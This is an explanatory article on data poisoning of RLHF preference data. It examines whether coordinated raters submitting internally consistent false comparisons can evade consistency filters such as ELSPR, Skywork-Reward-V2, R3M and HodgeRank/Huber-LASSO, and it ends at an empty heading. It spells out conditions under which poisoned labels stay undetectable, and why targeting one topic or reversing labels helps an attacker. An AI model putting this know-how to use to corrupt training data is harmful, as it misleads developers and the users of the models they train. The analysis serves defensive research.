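# Can coordinated poisoners exploit filters that trust internally consistent preference data?

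## What are preference data, consistency filters and poisoning?

Preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two answers from an AI model is better. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is engaging. Raters make some of these judgments carelessly, so developers clean the data before training, and much of this cleaning relies on consistency. A consistency filter is a rule that removes, reverses or gives less weight to comparisons that conflict with other comparisons, other raters' judgments or a model's prediction. Poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data to alter what a model learns.

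Suppose a group of raters agrees in advance to submit the same false judgments. Could they pass a consistency filter while it removes the honest raters who contradict them?

Trusting consistent preference data is usually sensible. Five people choosing at random between two answers will all agree only one time in sixteen, so when five raters do agree, they have probably read both answers and seen the same difference. That inference requires the raters to err independently. People who settled their choices beforehand will agree every time, whether or not they have read anything. Consistency checks may still help against such a group, because it has to outweigh the honest raters somewhere and the developer may hold information that the group can't alter.

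### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference comparison is one rater's record of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA gathered such records for about 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five people independently graded each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked neither answer as valid. They also wrote a sentence or two to explain their choice. Two outside firms, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the more than 6,400 raters, so a developer in NVIDIA's position knows its raters mostly through its suppliers.

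Most methods for learning from these data assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that raters pick the higher-scoring answer more reliably as the gap widens. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard form of the assumption. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability that a rater picks the better answer is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. An honest rater therefore picks the worse answer about 27% of the time, which is ordinary noise under the model. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101 and 100 would also give 73%.

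A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to give each answer a score. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which each comparison carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If the model already scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and the comparison pulls on the scores 2.7 times as strongly. The penalty doesn't depend on why a label is surprising, so a lie pulls on the scores in the same way as an honest correction, meaning a true comparison that contradicts most of the other data on the same question.

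The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does away with the separate reward model. An answer's score becomes a measure of how much more likely the language model in training is to write it than the model it started from:

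score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. The full score also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels it. With these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, training on the comparisons directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. False comparisons then affect the language model itself, and the team has no separate scoring model to examine, although it can still compute the implied scores.

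### What "consistent" can mean

A rater can be consistent with their own earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Transitivity is a related check that doesn't require a second session. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

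Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add checks on whether a judgment survives a change of wording or of the order of presentation. They found one rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which suggests the rater had no opinion to measure. But they acknowledge that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass such checks while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. They have honest raters in mind, but it seems that a rater who lies by a fixed rule would pass too.

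This kind of filtering also favors some honest people's judgments over others'. In one dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters judged content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to the same paper, it is an open question whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

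Consistency between raters is usually called agreement. For each pair, NVIDIA's team kept the three judgments that were closest together. Agreement among those was 0.89 on weighted kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement can be much lower in raw data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured 0.27 in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs. The datasets differ, so filtering can't account for the whole gap, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment. But filtering can remove a lot of data. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the company and its vendor excluded roughly half of all annotations, and the vendor discarded the work of raters who persistently disagreed with others.

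Some of the data that consistency filters remove reflects honest taste. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that agreement is a reasonable test when raters are meant to converge on a standard, such as the facts or the developer's wishes, but the wrong one when the aim is to record the range of views in a population. Coyne reports that in 2022 OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, while Anthropic did not filter by agreement and banned only a small number of people for very poor work. OpenAI's test compared applicants with trusted judgments, which are comparisons made or checked by someone the developer has independent reason to rely on. Because the standard comes from outside the group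 being tested, liars can't shift it by agreeing among themselves.

The remaining kind of consistency is agreement between a human label and a reward model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats a reward model as another annotator, counting the answer it scores higher as its preference. A developer can compare that preference with the human label and distrust the label where the two conflict. This works even when only one person rated each pair, but it is only as reliable as the comparisons used to train the reward model.

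### What the attacker can do

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) list ways to corrupt preference data: opening fake accounts, taking over real users' devices with malware, bribing raters, or placing people through an outsourcing firm. All of this costs money, so they give the attacker a budget, a maximum number of labels to change. Dividing the budget by the size of the dataset, or of some part of it, gives the contamination fraction, which is the share of those data that the attacker controls. The attacker may aim to promote or demote certain answers, for instance to keep a chatbot from giving out vaccine information. Wu and colleagues also point out that reading through the data by hand is a weak defence, because preferences have no correct answers to check against and a false label may look like an unusual taste.

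What an attacker can change depends on their access to the data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish flipping labels on existing pairs from injecting new pairs. A bribed rater working through an assigned queue can only flip labels, but someone inside a company that supplies whole batches of data could do both, and would then also influence which comparisons the dataset contains.

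A compromised supplier might also alter labels after honest raters had submitted them. The raters probably wouldn't notice, judging by an experiment with 50 participants in Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). In a fifth of the trials, the page that asked participants for their reasons showed the answer they had just rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. Raters in ordinary work may have even less chance of noticing a change, because they may never see their recorded choices again.

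What the attacker knows also matters. The attackers that Wu and colleagues study range from one who sees the whole dataset and the reward model's design to one who sees only part of the data. With a consistency filter, the attacker may also know the filter's rule and can then choose lies that fit it. Even without knowing the rule, an attacker can guess that agreement will help.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified worker accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier, which is part of Scale AI. One dealer told reporters that he obtained ten false accounts a day, and another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. These accounts support the claim that one operator can control many apparent raters, and that platforms catch some of them. The people in this trade wanted the wages that platforms pay in richer countries, and AlgorithmWatch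 reports no attempt to corrupt a model, so the investigation is not evidence that anyone has used false accounts for poisoning.

### Independent and coordinated error

Deliberate sabotage happens on a small scale. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that a contractor for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating.

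That doubt is reasonable when there is only one saboteur. If two answers are one point apart, each honest rater chooses correctly 73% of the time. When such raters err independently, a majority of five is right about 88% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right more than 99% of the time. Mistakes in different directions cancel, so one person's sabotage soon has little effect as the number of raters grows.

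Coordinated errors don't cancel out, because they all push in the same direction. A coordinated group here means raters or accounts that submit false comparisons designed to agree with one another. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that coordinated reports may come from several people colluding or from one adversary with many identities, and that they can agree closely while all being wrong. The paper discusses reports of benchmark scores (test results for AI models), but the same problem applies to preference comparisons. Twenty accounts following the same script provide no more evidence than one, so a filter that counts them as twenty independent sources will give them too much weight.

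The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. In another of his experiments, Wenbin Wu used a computer to reverse 30% of the labels in a training set. This flipped 23% of the resulting reward model's preferences when he chose the pairs with the clearest difference between the answers, and 40% when he chose the closest calls. Reversing half of all labels at random flipped 44%. No group of people planned these errors, so the experiment didn't test coordination. But it does mean that the number of false labels is a poor guide to the damage, and an attacker, unlike a tired rater, can choose which labels to falsify.

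A small example will help with the rest of the problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will cure a cold. Answer A explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses, answer B dodges the question, and answer C recommends taking them. Their true scores are 1, 0 and −1. When honest raters compare two answers, they usually pick the one with the higher score but sometimes make mistakes, at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A coordinated group always reports the reverse order, with C best and A worst.

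| Pair | Honest raters prefer | Coordinated group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 73% of the time | B, always |
| B and C | B, 73% of the time | C, always |
| A and C | A, 88% of the time | C, always |

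## How do current filters decide which preferences to keep?

The simplest consistency filters look for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An honest rater who compares all three answers about antibiotics will sometimes produce a cycle, about 13% of the time if the judgments are independent and the Bradley-Terry rates hold. Other filters compare each label with a reward model's scores, or give less weight during training to labels that fit badly. One recent method ignores the human labels and searches for a new set that is more consistent. Every filter relies on an assumption about what errors look like, and the designers mostly assumed that errors come from careless or confused raters.

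### Cycles among judgments

Researchers who crowdsource ratings of images and video have used the transitivity satisfaction rate to spot unreliable judgments. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the number of triples (sets of three items compared in pairs) with transitive judgments, divided by the number to which transitivity could apply. A rater with one cycle in ten triples scores 0.9, and a low score suggests that the rater wasn't paying attention.

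Studies differ in which triples of answers they count when measuring transitivity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, leaves out cases where answer B has beaten both A and C, because no judgment between A and C could then complete a cycle. Among the remaining triples, the AI judge GPT-4o broke transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

Careful workers can also produce intransitive preferences. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowdworkers compared documents for a search query, and the researchers combined their judgments. Transitivity held for 96% of document triples when workers had to pick a winner, but for only 75% when they could call a tie. When A tied with B and B tied with C, A tied with C 32% of the time. That makes sense if two differences too small to notice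 add up to one that people can see. A filter that treated every intransitive triple as a mistake would discard a lot of careful work.

Xu and colleagues note that the rate also requires raters to have compared every pair the same number of times. A dataset with a single pair of answers per prompt has no triples to check.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the individual judgments that cause cycles. The data came from an AI judge, Qwen2.5-Max, which compared 14 other models' answers to each question. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed.

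ELSPR treats the answers to a question as points on a graph. It draws an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner, or arrows both ways for a tie. It then finds groups of three or more answers in which the arrows can be followed from any answer to any other, and skips groups where every pair is a tie. Inside each remaining group, it replaces the arrows with a ranking based on how many had pointed to each answer, which is roughly that answer's number of wins. ELSPR keeps the judgments that match the new ranking and discards the rest. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has one win, so the new ranking is a three-way tie and all three judgments are discarded.

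Filtering kept about 80% of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to judge answers, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. Filtering cut the share of answers that the model placed in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%. This measure counts answers rather than triples, so it is much higher than the rates above. Dropping a random 20% of the data made little difference, so it mattered which judgments were removed. But the model's agreement with human majority verdicts rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

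ELSPR assumes that cycles come from ambiguous or low-quality comparisons, and that the number of wins gives the right order. An attacker could exploit the win count. If false judgments give C more wins than A inside a cycle, ELSPR will delete a true judgment that A beats C. False judgments that all follow one order don't create a cycle among themselves. The experiment used data from only one AI judge, so it couldn't show how ELSPR treats competing groups of raters.

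### Agreement with a reward model

Developers can compare labels with a reward model's preferences even when each prompt has only two answers. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran this check on five public datasets for DPO. The reward model's preferences matched only 70–80% of the labels in four of them, and more in the fifth, which consists of programming tasks. The researchers suspect that some of the conflicting labels were arbitrary choices between near-identical answers. Neither the reward model's scores nor ratings of prompt quality were enough alone, but by combining them the researchers selected a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

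*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger filter, which the company Skywork AI used to cut 40 million public preference pairs to 26 million. One reason to remove contradictions was that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

The filter keeps a public pair if its label agrees with the gold reward model and with either a second reward model or the AI judges. The gold model learned only from pairs checked by fewer than 20 trained annotators, who used search engines for factual claims and AI tools to run code. The AI judges then labeled many more pairs, guided by similar examples that the annotators had checked. The second reward model learned from the judges' labels, and the team kept the version that best predicted the human-checked labels.

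The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs, so that the recorded loser became the winner. Adding these reversed pairs to the training data raised its best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. When people judged random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models, they agreed with only 71% of kept labels and 60% of reversed ones, so a filter built on those models would get about four in ten reversals wrong.

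Most of the benefit seems to come from the human-checked labels. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the method over eight rounds of its first stage, which builds the reward models. Unfiltered data gave a final score of 72.2. Filtering with human guidance raised this to 79.0, and reversing labels added another 4 points. Without human guidance, filtering reached only 74.2 and reversal added 0.3. Reversal helps when the filter has good evidence of which answer is right, and otherwise does very little.

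Reversing labels also does more damage than deleting them when the filter is wrong. Suppose six coordinated raters and four honest ones compare answer A, which says that antibiotics don't work on viruses, with answer C, which recommends taking them for a cold. The coordinated raters all choose C, and the honest raters all choose A. If the filter's reward model has learned to prefer C, deleting the conflicting labels leaves six votes for C and none for A. Reversing them turns the four honest votes into votes for C, making it ten to none. Unless the developer keeps the original labels, the data no longer show that anyone disagreed.

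Skywork's filter would resist this attack if its gold model had learned the truth about antibiotics from the human-checked pairs. But people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, so the gold model has to generalize to millions of others. If it is wrong about a topic, it will probably err in the same direction each time, and a figure of 92% over random samples could hide that. Liu and colleagues report no test with deliberately false labels, so their human check applies to ordinary public data rather than data under attack.

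### Two models that check each other

A reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it has learned something false, it will penalize true labels heavily and remove them, so a larger share of the remaining labels will be false. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with collaborative reward modeling, in which two reward models choose each other's training data.

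The method starts from the penalty described earlier, which is high when a model gives the recorded choice a low probability. Zhang, Jing and colleagues first tracked this penalty for each pair in a public dataset. They found that a reward model trained on the half with the lowest penalties led to a better chatbot than one trained on everything. On harmlessness prompts, its answers beat reference answers 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the chatbot based on the full dataset. Some of the high-penalty labels were plainly bad, including one that favored instructions for stealing a neighbor's jewelry over a reply that declined to help.

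In the full method, both models score every batch of pairs, and each selects the pairs with the lowest penalties for the other to train on. The developer decides in advance what share to drop, which was 30% in the noisiest test. Pairs with a clear gap between the scores come first, so that neither model falls far behind.

For that test, the researchers reversed each label with a probability of 40%. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, collaborative training scored 74.4 and ordinary training 64.4. A single model that filtered its own data scored 67.6, so the second model seems to matter. The gain was much smaller on new pairs from the same source as the training data, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.1%.

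Among the 40% of pairs with the highest penalties, 83% had reversed labels. If 40 labels in 100 are false, removing the 40 with the highest penalties takes out about 33 false labels and 7 true ones, a large improvement that leaves about 7 false labels among the remaining 60. But a reward model trained in the ordinary way already reached 78%, which suggests that random flips are fairly easy to find.

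Randomly flipped labels are easy to find because nothing predicts which ones will be reversed, so a model can only memorize them one by one. A coordinated group's labels follow a rule, which models are good at learning from examples. Once a model had learned it, the penalties on the group's labels would fall. Both models draw on the same dataset, so both would probably learn the same false rule. Zhang, Jing and colleagues mention deliberate label flipping as a source of bad data but test only random flips. They also suggest that experts or a stronger model could relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate how much of it is wrong, which might expose an attack that the penalties had missed.

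### False labels as rare exceptions

Some methods keep every label and limit the influence of those that fit badly. Xu and colleagues did this for rankings in 2014 by giving each comparison its own error term. They proved that their method can identify false comparisons if there are few of them, they are far enough from the truth, and the pairs were chosen at random. Unlike the transitivity satisfaction rate, the method works on incomplete data.

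Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the idea to reward models under the name R3M. They add a term δ to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the recorded winner has score a and the other answer has score b, the probability of the recorded choice becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + δ)))

Every comparison has its own δ, which is normally zero. When a label conflicts badly with the scores, training can raise δ to treat the label as an exception, so the scores change less. Each unit of δ adds a fixed amount, λ, to the penalty, so training raises δ sparingly.

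R3M's update rule limits the force with which any label can pull on the scores to λ. Without δ, a label that contradicts the model's scores by one point pulls with a force of 0.73. If λ is 0.3, that force drops to 0.3, and it would stay there even if the gap were ten points. An honest correction therefore keeps some influence, which makes R3M gentler than deleting or reversing labels. But the limit does not weaken a deliberately false label that the model has already learned, because that label no longer conflicts with the scores.

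R3M is the only one of these training methods with a theory that explicitly allows for deliberate corruption. Bukharin and colleagues let false labels fall anywhere in the data and prove that the learned scores approach the true ones as the dataset grows, provided the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Going from 100 false labels among 10,000 to 1,000 among a million would meet this condition, because the contamination fraction falls from 1% to 0.1%. A group that supplies 5% of every batch would violate it. The bound on the error includes a term proportional to the contamination fraction, and with a constant 5% that term never shrinks. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that R3M succeeds against such a group, although it still might.

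The bound also measures average error, weighted by how often each comparison appears in the data, so a large error on a few rarely compared answers would barely affect it.

Bukharin and colleagues came close to testing R3M against consistently false labels. In three simulated robot tasks, they generated labels from several kinds of rater, including a shortsighted one that was perfectly consistent but often wrong. In its most extreme version, this rater gave full weight to the last moment of the robot's movement, 30% to the moment before and 9% to the one before that. R3M beat ordinary training on all three tasks with every kind of rater. This is encouraging, but the simulation had no honest raters for the shortsighted ones to outvote, and judging a movement by its final moments will often give the right answer anyway. For language models, the researchers added only random label flips, and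 R3M also helped there.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use coherence to produce labels in the first place. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, ignores human labels. It relies on a pretrained language model, meaning one that has learned from large amounts of text but has had no further training to act as an assistant. The method gives each possible set of labels a score:

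score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The method measures mutual predictability by having the model estimate how likely each label is, given all the others, and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. In preference data, a contradiction means labeling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions in the score. The search typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

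Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The other two compare writing correct code with cheating on software tests in the same way. Labels that favor lying and cheating are as free of contradictions as labels that favor honesty and correct code, so counting contradictions can't separate the two sets. The set that favors honesty and correct code scores higher because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability, given its training data.

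The method works well. On Alpaca, a set of user requests with two answers each, training on the method's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels. On questions about common misconceptions, it gave 90.9%, close to the 92.0% from correct labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant this way. On average, it matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and code.

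Consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy, even among honest people. In one comparison, five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They never contradicted themselves about the same pair, which is a limited form of consistency, but only 60% of their labels were right on the test set.

The method fails when the pretrained model has no information about what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. The resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

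This method doesn't ask raters for labels, so a coordinated group has no direct way to poison it. The group could do so if a developer used the same score to filter human labels. A pretrained model's training data probably covers colds and antibiotics well enough for the model to assign the group's ranking a low probability. The data would include little about a developer's house style or a newly released product, so the group's labels on those topics might well be the most coherent. Wen and colleagues didn't test such an attack, but in the closest experiment in their paper, they began the search with labels that were all wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately because the search could revise those labels later, which a filter that only keeps or drops human labels can't do.

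### Random flips and planned errors

None of these papers tests raters who agree in advance on false labels for answers that honest raters also label. Randomly flipping even 40% of labels is a poor substitute, because true labels still lead by about three to two on almost every topic. A model can learn the true preferences from that majority and then identify the flipped labels as exceptions. A coordinated group could use far fewer false labels, put them all on one topic, and form the majority there. The reward model might then learn the false preference first and treat the honest labels as noise.

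| Filter | Signal trusted | Assumption about errors | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity satisfaction rate | Absence of cycles | Unreliable raters contradict themselves | Ordinary judgments by crowdworkers and AI judges |
| ELSPR | Win counts inside cycles | Bad judgments create cycles, and the better answer wins more often | One AI judge's own inconsistencies |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gold reward model, plus a second reward model or AI judges | Labels that conflict with models trained on human-checked data are probably wrong | Errors already present in public data |
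| Collaborative reward modeling | Low penalties from a second model | False labels are hard to learn | Random flips of 20% and 40% |
| R3M | Fit with the learned scores | False labels are a small and shrinking share of the data | Simulated raters, including consistently shortsighted ones, and random flips |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | Labels that predict one another | The pretrained model already understands the quality to be judged | Starting labels that were all wrong |

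## Why can a false but orderly set of preferences pass a consistency check?

A set of comparisons is consistent when some list of scores would produce it, whether or not those scores are true. Suppose the raters in the antibiotics example record how much better one answer is than another. Honest raters put A one point above B, B one point above C, and A two points above C. The coordinated group reports −1, −1 and −2 for the same pairs, which is what honest raters would report if C were the best answer and A the worst. In both sets, the first two numbers add up to the third, so a consistency check can't show which set is true.

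### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, a method that ranks items from comparisons and measures how well the comparisons fit together. It treats each answer as a point and links each pair that raters compared. Every link carries a margin, the average amount by which raters preferred one answer to the other. If raters only pick winners, the margin can be the natural logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred, so a 73% preference gives a margin of about 1 and an 88% preference gives about 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin equals the difference between the two answers' scores.

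HodgeRank splits the margins into two parts. One part comes from the list of scores that best matches the margins, meaning the list with the smallest sum of squared errors. The other part is what those scores leave unexplained, and it always consists of cycles. With three answers, the size of the cycle is

(A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A)

where "C over A" is the margin of A over C with its sign reversed. If the margins come from scores a, b and c, this sum is (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which is zero whatever the scores are. The honest margins give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the group's give −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. A careless rater who gets only A and C the wrong way round reports 1, 1 and −2, which makes a cycle of size 4.

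Jiang and colleagues call the size of the unexplained part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When it is small, they expect the ranking to reflect a majority consensus, which is a weaker claim than that the ranking is true. A large value doesn't show which comparison caused the problem. For the careless rater, the best scores are −1/3 for A, 0 for B and 1/3 for C, and they miss all three margins by 4/3. Finding the mistake takes more comparisons of the same answers.

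Mixing the group's labels with honest ones doesn't create a cycle. If the group supplies a share p of the labels on every pair, each average margin is the honest margin multiplied by (1 − 2p), so the three margins still add up.

| Who supplies the labels | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Group supplies 25% on each pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
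| Group supplies 75% on each pair | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Group only | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| One careless rater | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The ranking reverses when the group supplies more than half the labels, and the certificate stays at zero throughout. This depends on the group having the same share of labels on all three pairs. If it supplied 60% of the labels on A and C and none on the other pairs, the margins would be 1, 1 and −0.4, and the cycle would be 2.4. So a group that targets only one pair is easier to notice than one that lies evenly across a related set of answers.

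If the developer records each win as +1 and each loss as −1, a consistent order no longer gives a sum of exactly zero. Jiang and colleagues note that the sum has size 1 for a consistent triple and size 3 for a cycle. An honest rater who ranks A, B, C and a liar who ranks C, B, A both get a sum of size 1.

### Where Huber-LASSO looks for errors

The robust ranking method of Xu and colleagues, which gives every comparison its own error term, builds on HodgeRank. They call it Huber-LASSO, after a classic form of robust regression and a technique for finding solutions that are mostly zeros. It starts from the model

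Y = Xθ + γ + noise

Y lists the recorded margins, with one entry for each rater's comparison. θ lists the true scores. X is a grid of numbers that turns scores into differences, so the row for a comparison of A and C has 1 under A, −1 under C and 0 under B. γ lists the errors that the method is meant to find, and it should be zero for most comparisons. The noise represents small, ordinary disagreements.

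Huber-LASSO picks the θ and γ that make the following total as small as possible:

½‖Y − Xθ − γ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

The first term sums the remaining squared errors. The second adds λ for each unit of γ, so the method marks a comparison as an outlier only when it differs from the fitted scores by more than λ.

Xu and colleagues show that this problem splits into two steps, one that finds γ and another that fits the scores to the corrected data. The step that finds γ ignores everything inside the column space of X, which is the collection of all margins that some list of scores would produce exactly. Write Q for the operation that removes this part of the data and keeps the cyclic remainder. Since Xθ is a set of margins produced by scores, Q turns it into zero, and

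QY = QXθ + Qγ + Q(noise) = Qγ + Q(noise)

The true scores have dropped out of the equation, so the method can look for errors before estimating the scores. But Q also removes any part of γ that looks like a set of score differences.

Random errors are rarely that orderly, and Huber-LASSO is very good at finding them. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 comparisons of 16 items and reversed a random 40% of them. The method ranked a reversed comparison as more suspicious than a true one about 90% of the time. With 5,000 comparisons, the figure was 98%. It fell to chance only when they reversed half the data.

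### Lies that look like a change in scores

Now suppose the false part of the data is γ = Xd, where d is a list of changes to the scores. Then Qγ = QXd = 0, so the step that looks for errors receives only the noise. The full data become

Y = Xθ + Xd + noise = X(θ + d) + noise

The poisoned data are the same data that honest raters would have produced if the true scores had been θ + d. The method therefore flags the same comparisons it would have flagged without the attack, and the fitted scores shift by the full d.

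In the antibiotics example, the true scores of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. The group's lies correspond to d = (−2, 0, 2), which lowers A by two points and raises C by two. Xd is then −2 for A over B, −2 for B over C and −4 for A over C. Adding these to the honest margins of 1, 1 and 2 gives the group's reports of −1, −1 and −2.

Changing λ or using a different penalty on γ wouldn't help, because a list of scores already fits the data with every entry of γ at zero. The same seems to be true of R3M, which adds a correction term δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for the same purpose as γ.

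The condition γ = Xd is hard to meet, though, because X has a row for every comparison that anyone made, and the equation must hold for each of them. If two answers have different entries in d, every comparison between them must be falsified. A single honest comparison of A and C would break the equality, because its entry in γ is zero and its entry in Xd is −4. The group therefore leaves no trace only when it supplies every comparison between the answers it has moved and the rest.

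Suppose the group only wants to raise C by four points, which would put it above A. The group has to control every comparison that involves C, but it can leave the comparisons of A and B to honest raters. The margins would then be 1 for A over B, −3 for B over C and −2 for A over C, so the margins around the cycle add up to 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. If the developer deleted the group's comparisons, the remaining data wouldn't show how C ranks against A or B.

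Engineers have studied the same problem in power grids, where an operator estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings and distrusts readings that don't fit. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, prove that if false readings don't change how well the data fit the estimate, the operator could not work out the full state after removing them. In a standard test grid with 17 measurements, an attacker needed to falsify only two.

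How hard the condition is to meet depends on how many comparisons the developer has collected. If m comparisons connect n answers, the data contain m − n + 1 independent checks, because fitting the scores uses up n − 1 comparisons. Three answers with one comparison per pair give one check, on the cycle they form. Five raters judging one pair give four checks, all on whether the raters agree, so a coordinated group that fills all five places will pass. One rater judging one pair gives no checks. Many preference datasets have two answers and one label per prompt, so a liar can satisfy the condition on each prompt without coordinating with anyone.

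A reward model adds a restriction that this count leaves out. HodgeRank gives each answer its own score, but a reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so the scores of answers to different prompts depend on the same parameters. False comparisons about antibiotics might therefore conflict with honest comparisons about antiviral drugs, even if nobody compared the two sets of answers. The same algebra applies to a simple model of this kind if each row of X holds the difference in features between two answers. The check then can't detect the false comparisons if some change in the parameters matches them without affecting any honest comparison. A large model probably has enough parameters to change its scores on one narrow topic without changing them on most others, but this is a guess about trained networks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

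### Random errors and planned ones

The difference between random and planned errors also appears in research on reconstructing positions from pairwise measurements. A typical task is to work out which way many cameras were pointing from estimates of the rotation between pairs of them. In *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, Lerman and Shi (2019) judge each measurement by the cycles it belongs to, since correct rotations around a cycle should bring you back to where you started.

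One method can provably recover the truth at any error rate below 100%, given enough measurements, if the bad measurements are replaced by uniformly random values. Against an adversary who chooses the errors, the proof needs a stricter condition, which limits the share of corrupted cycles around each measurement. *Message Passing Least Squares Framework and its Application to Rotation Synchronization* (2020) explains that in common models of random error, a cycle containing bad measurements has zero probability of being consistent. An adversary can make the bad measurements consistent with each other, so a method may mistake them for good ones.

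This can also happen without an adversary. According to the same paper, ambiguous scenes sometimes produce wrong camera rotations that agree with one another. Preferences could likewise be wrong but consistent if many raters shared a misconception about antibiotics, and no consistency check could distinguish those raters from a coordinated group. These theorems don't apply directly to reward models, because they cover rotations and similar quantities, while preference scores have no upper limit. They still support the earlier doubts about tests with random flips.

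In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker with complete information can make HodgeRank produce a ranking of the attacker's choice. In their experiments on simulated and real data, attackers put a chosen item first, and the attack can also work with incomplete information. They attacked HodgeRank and another ranking method without an outlier filter in front of them, so the results show that an attacker can control the ranking, but not that the attacker can do so undetected.

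### When honest raters judge the same pairs

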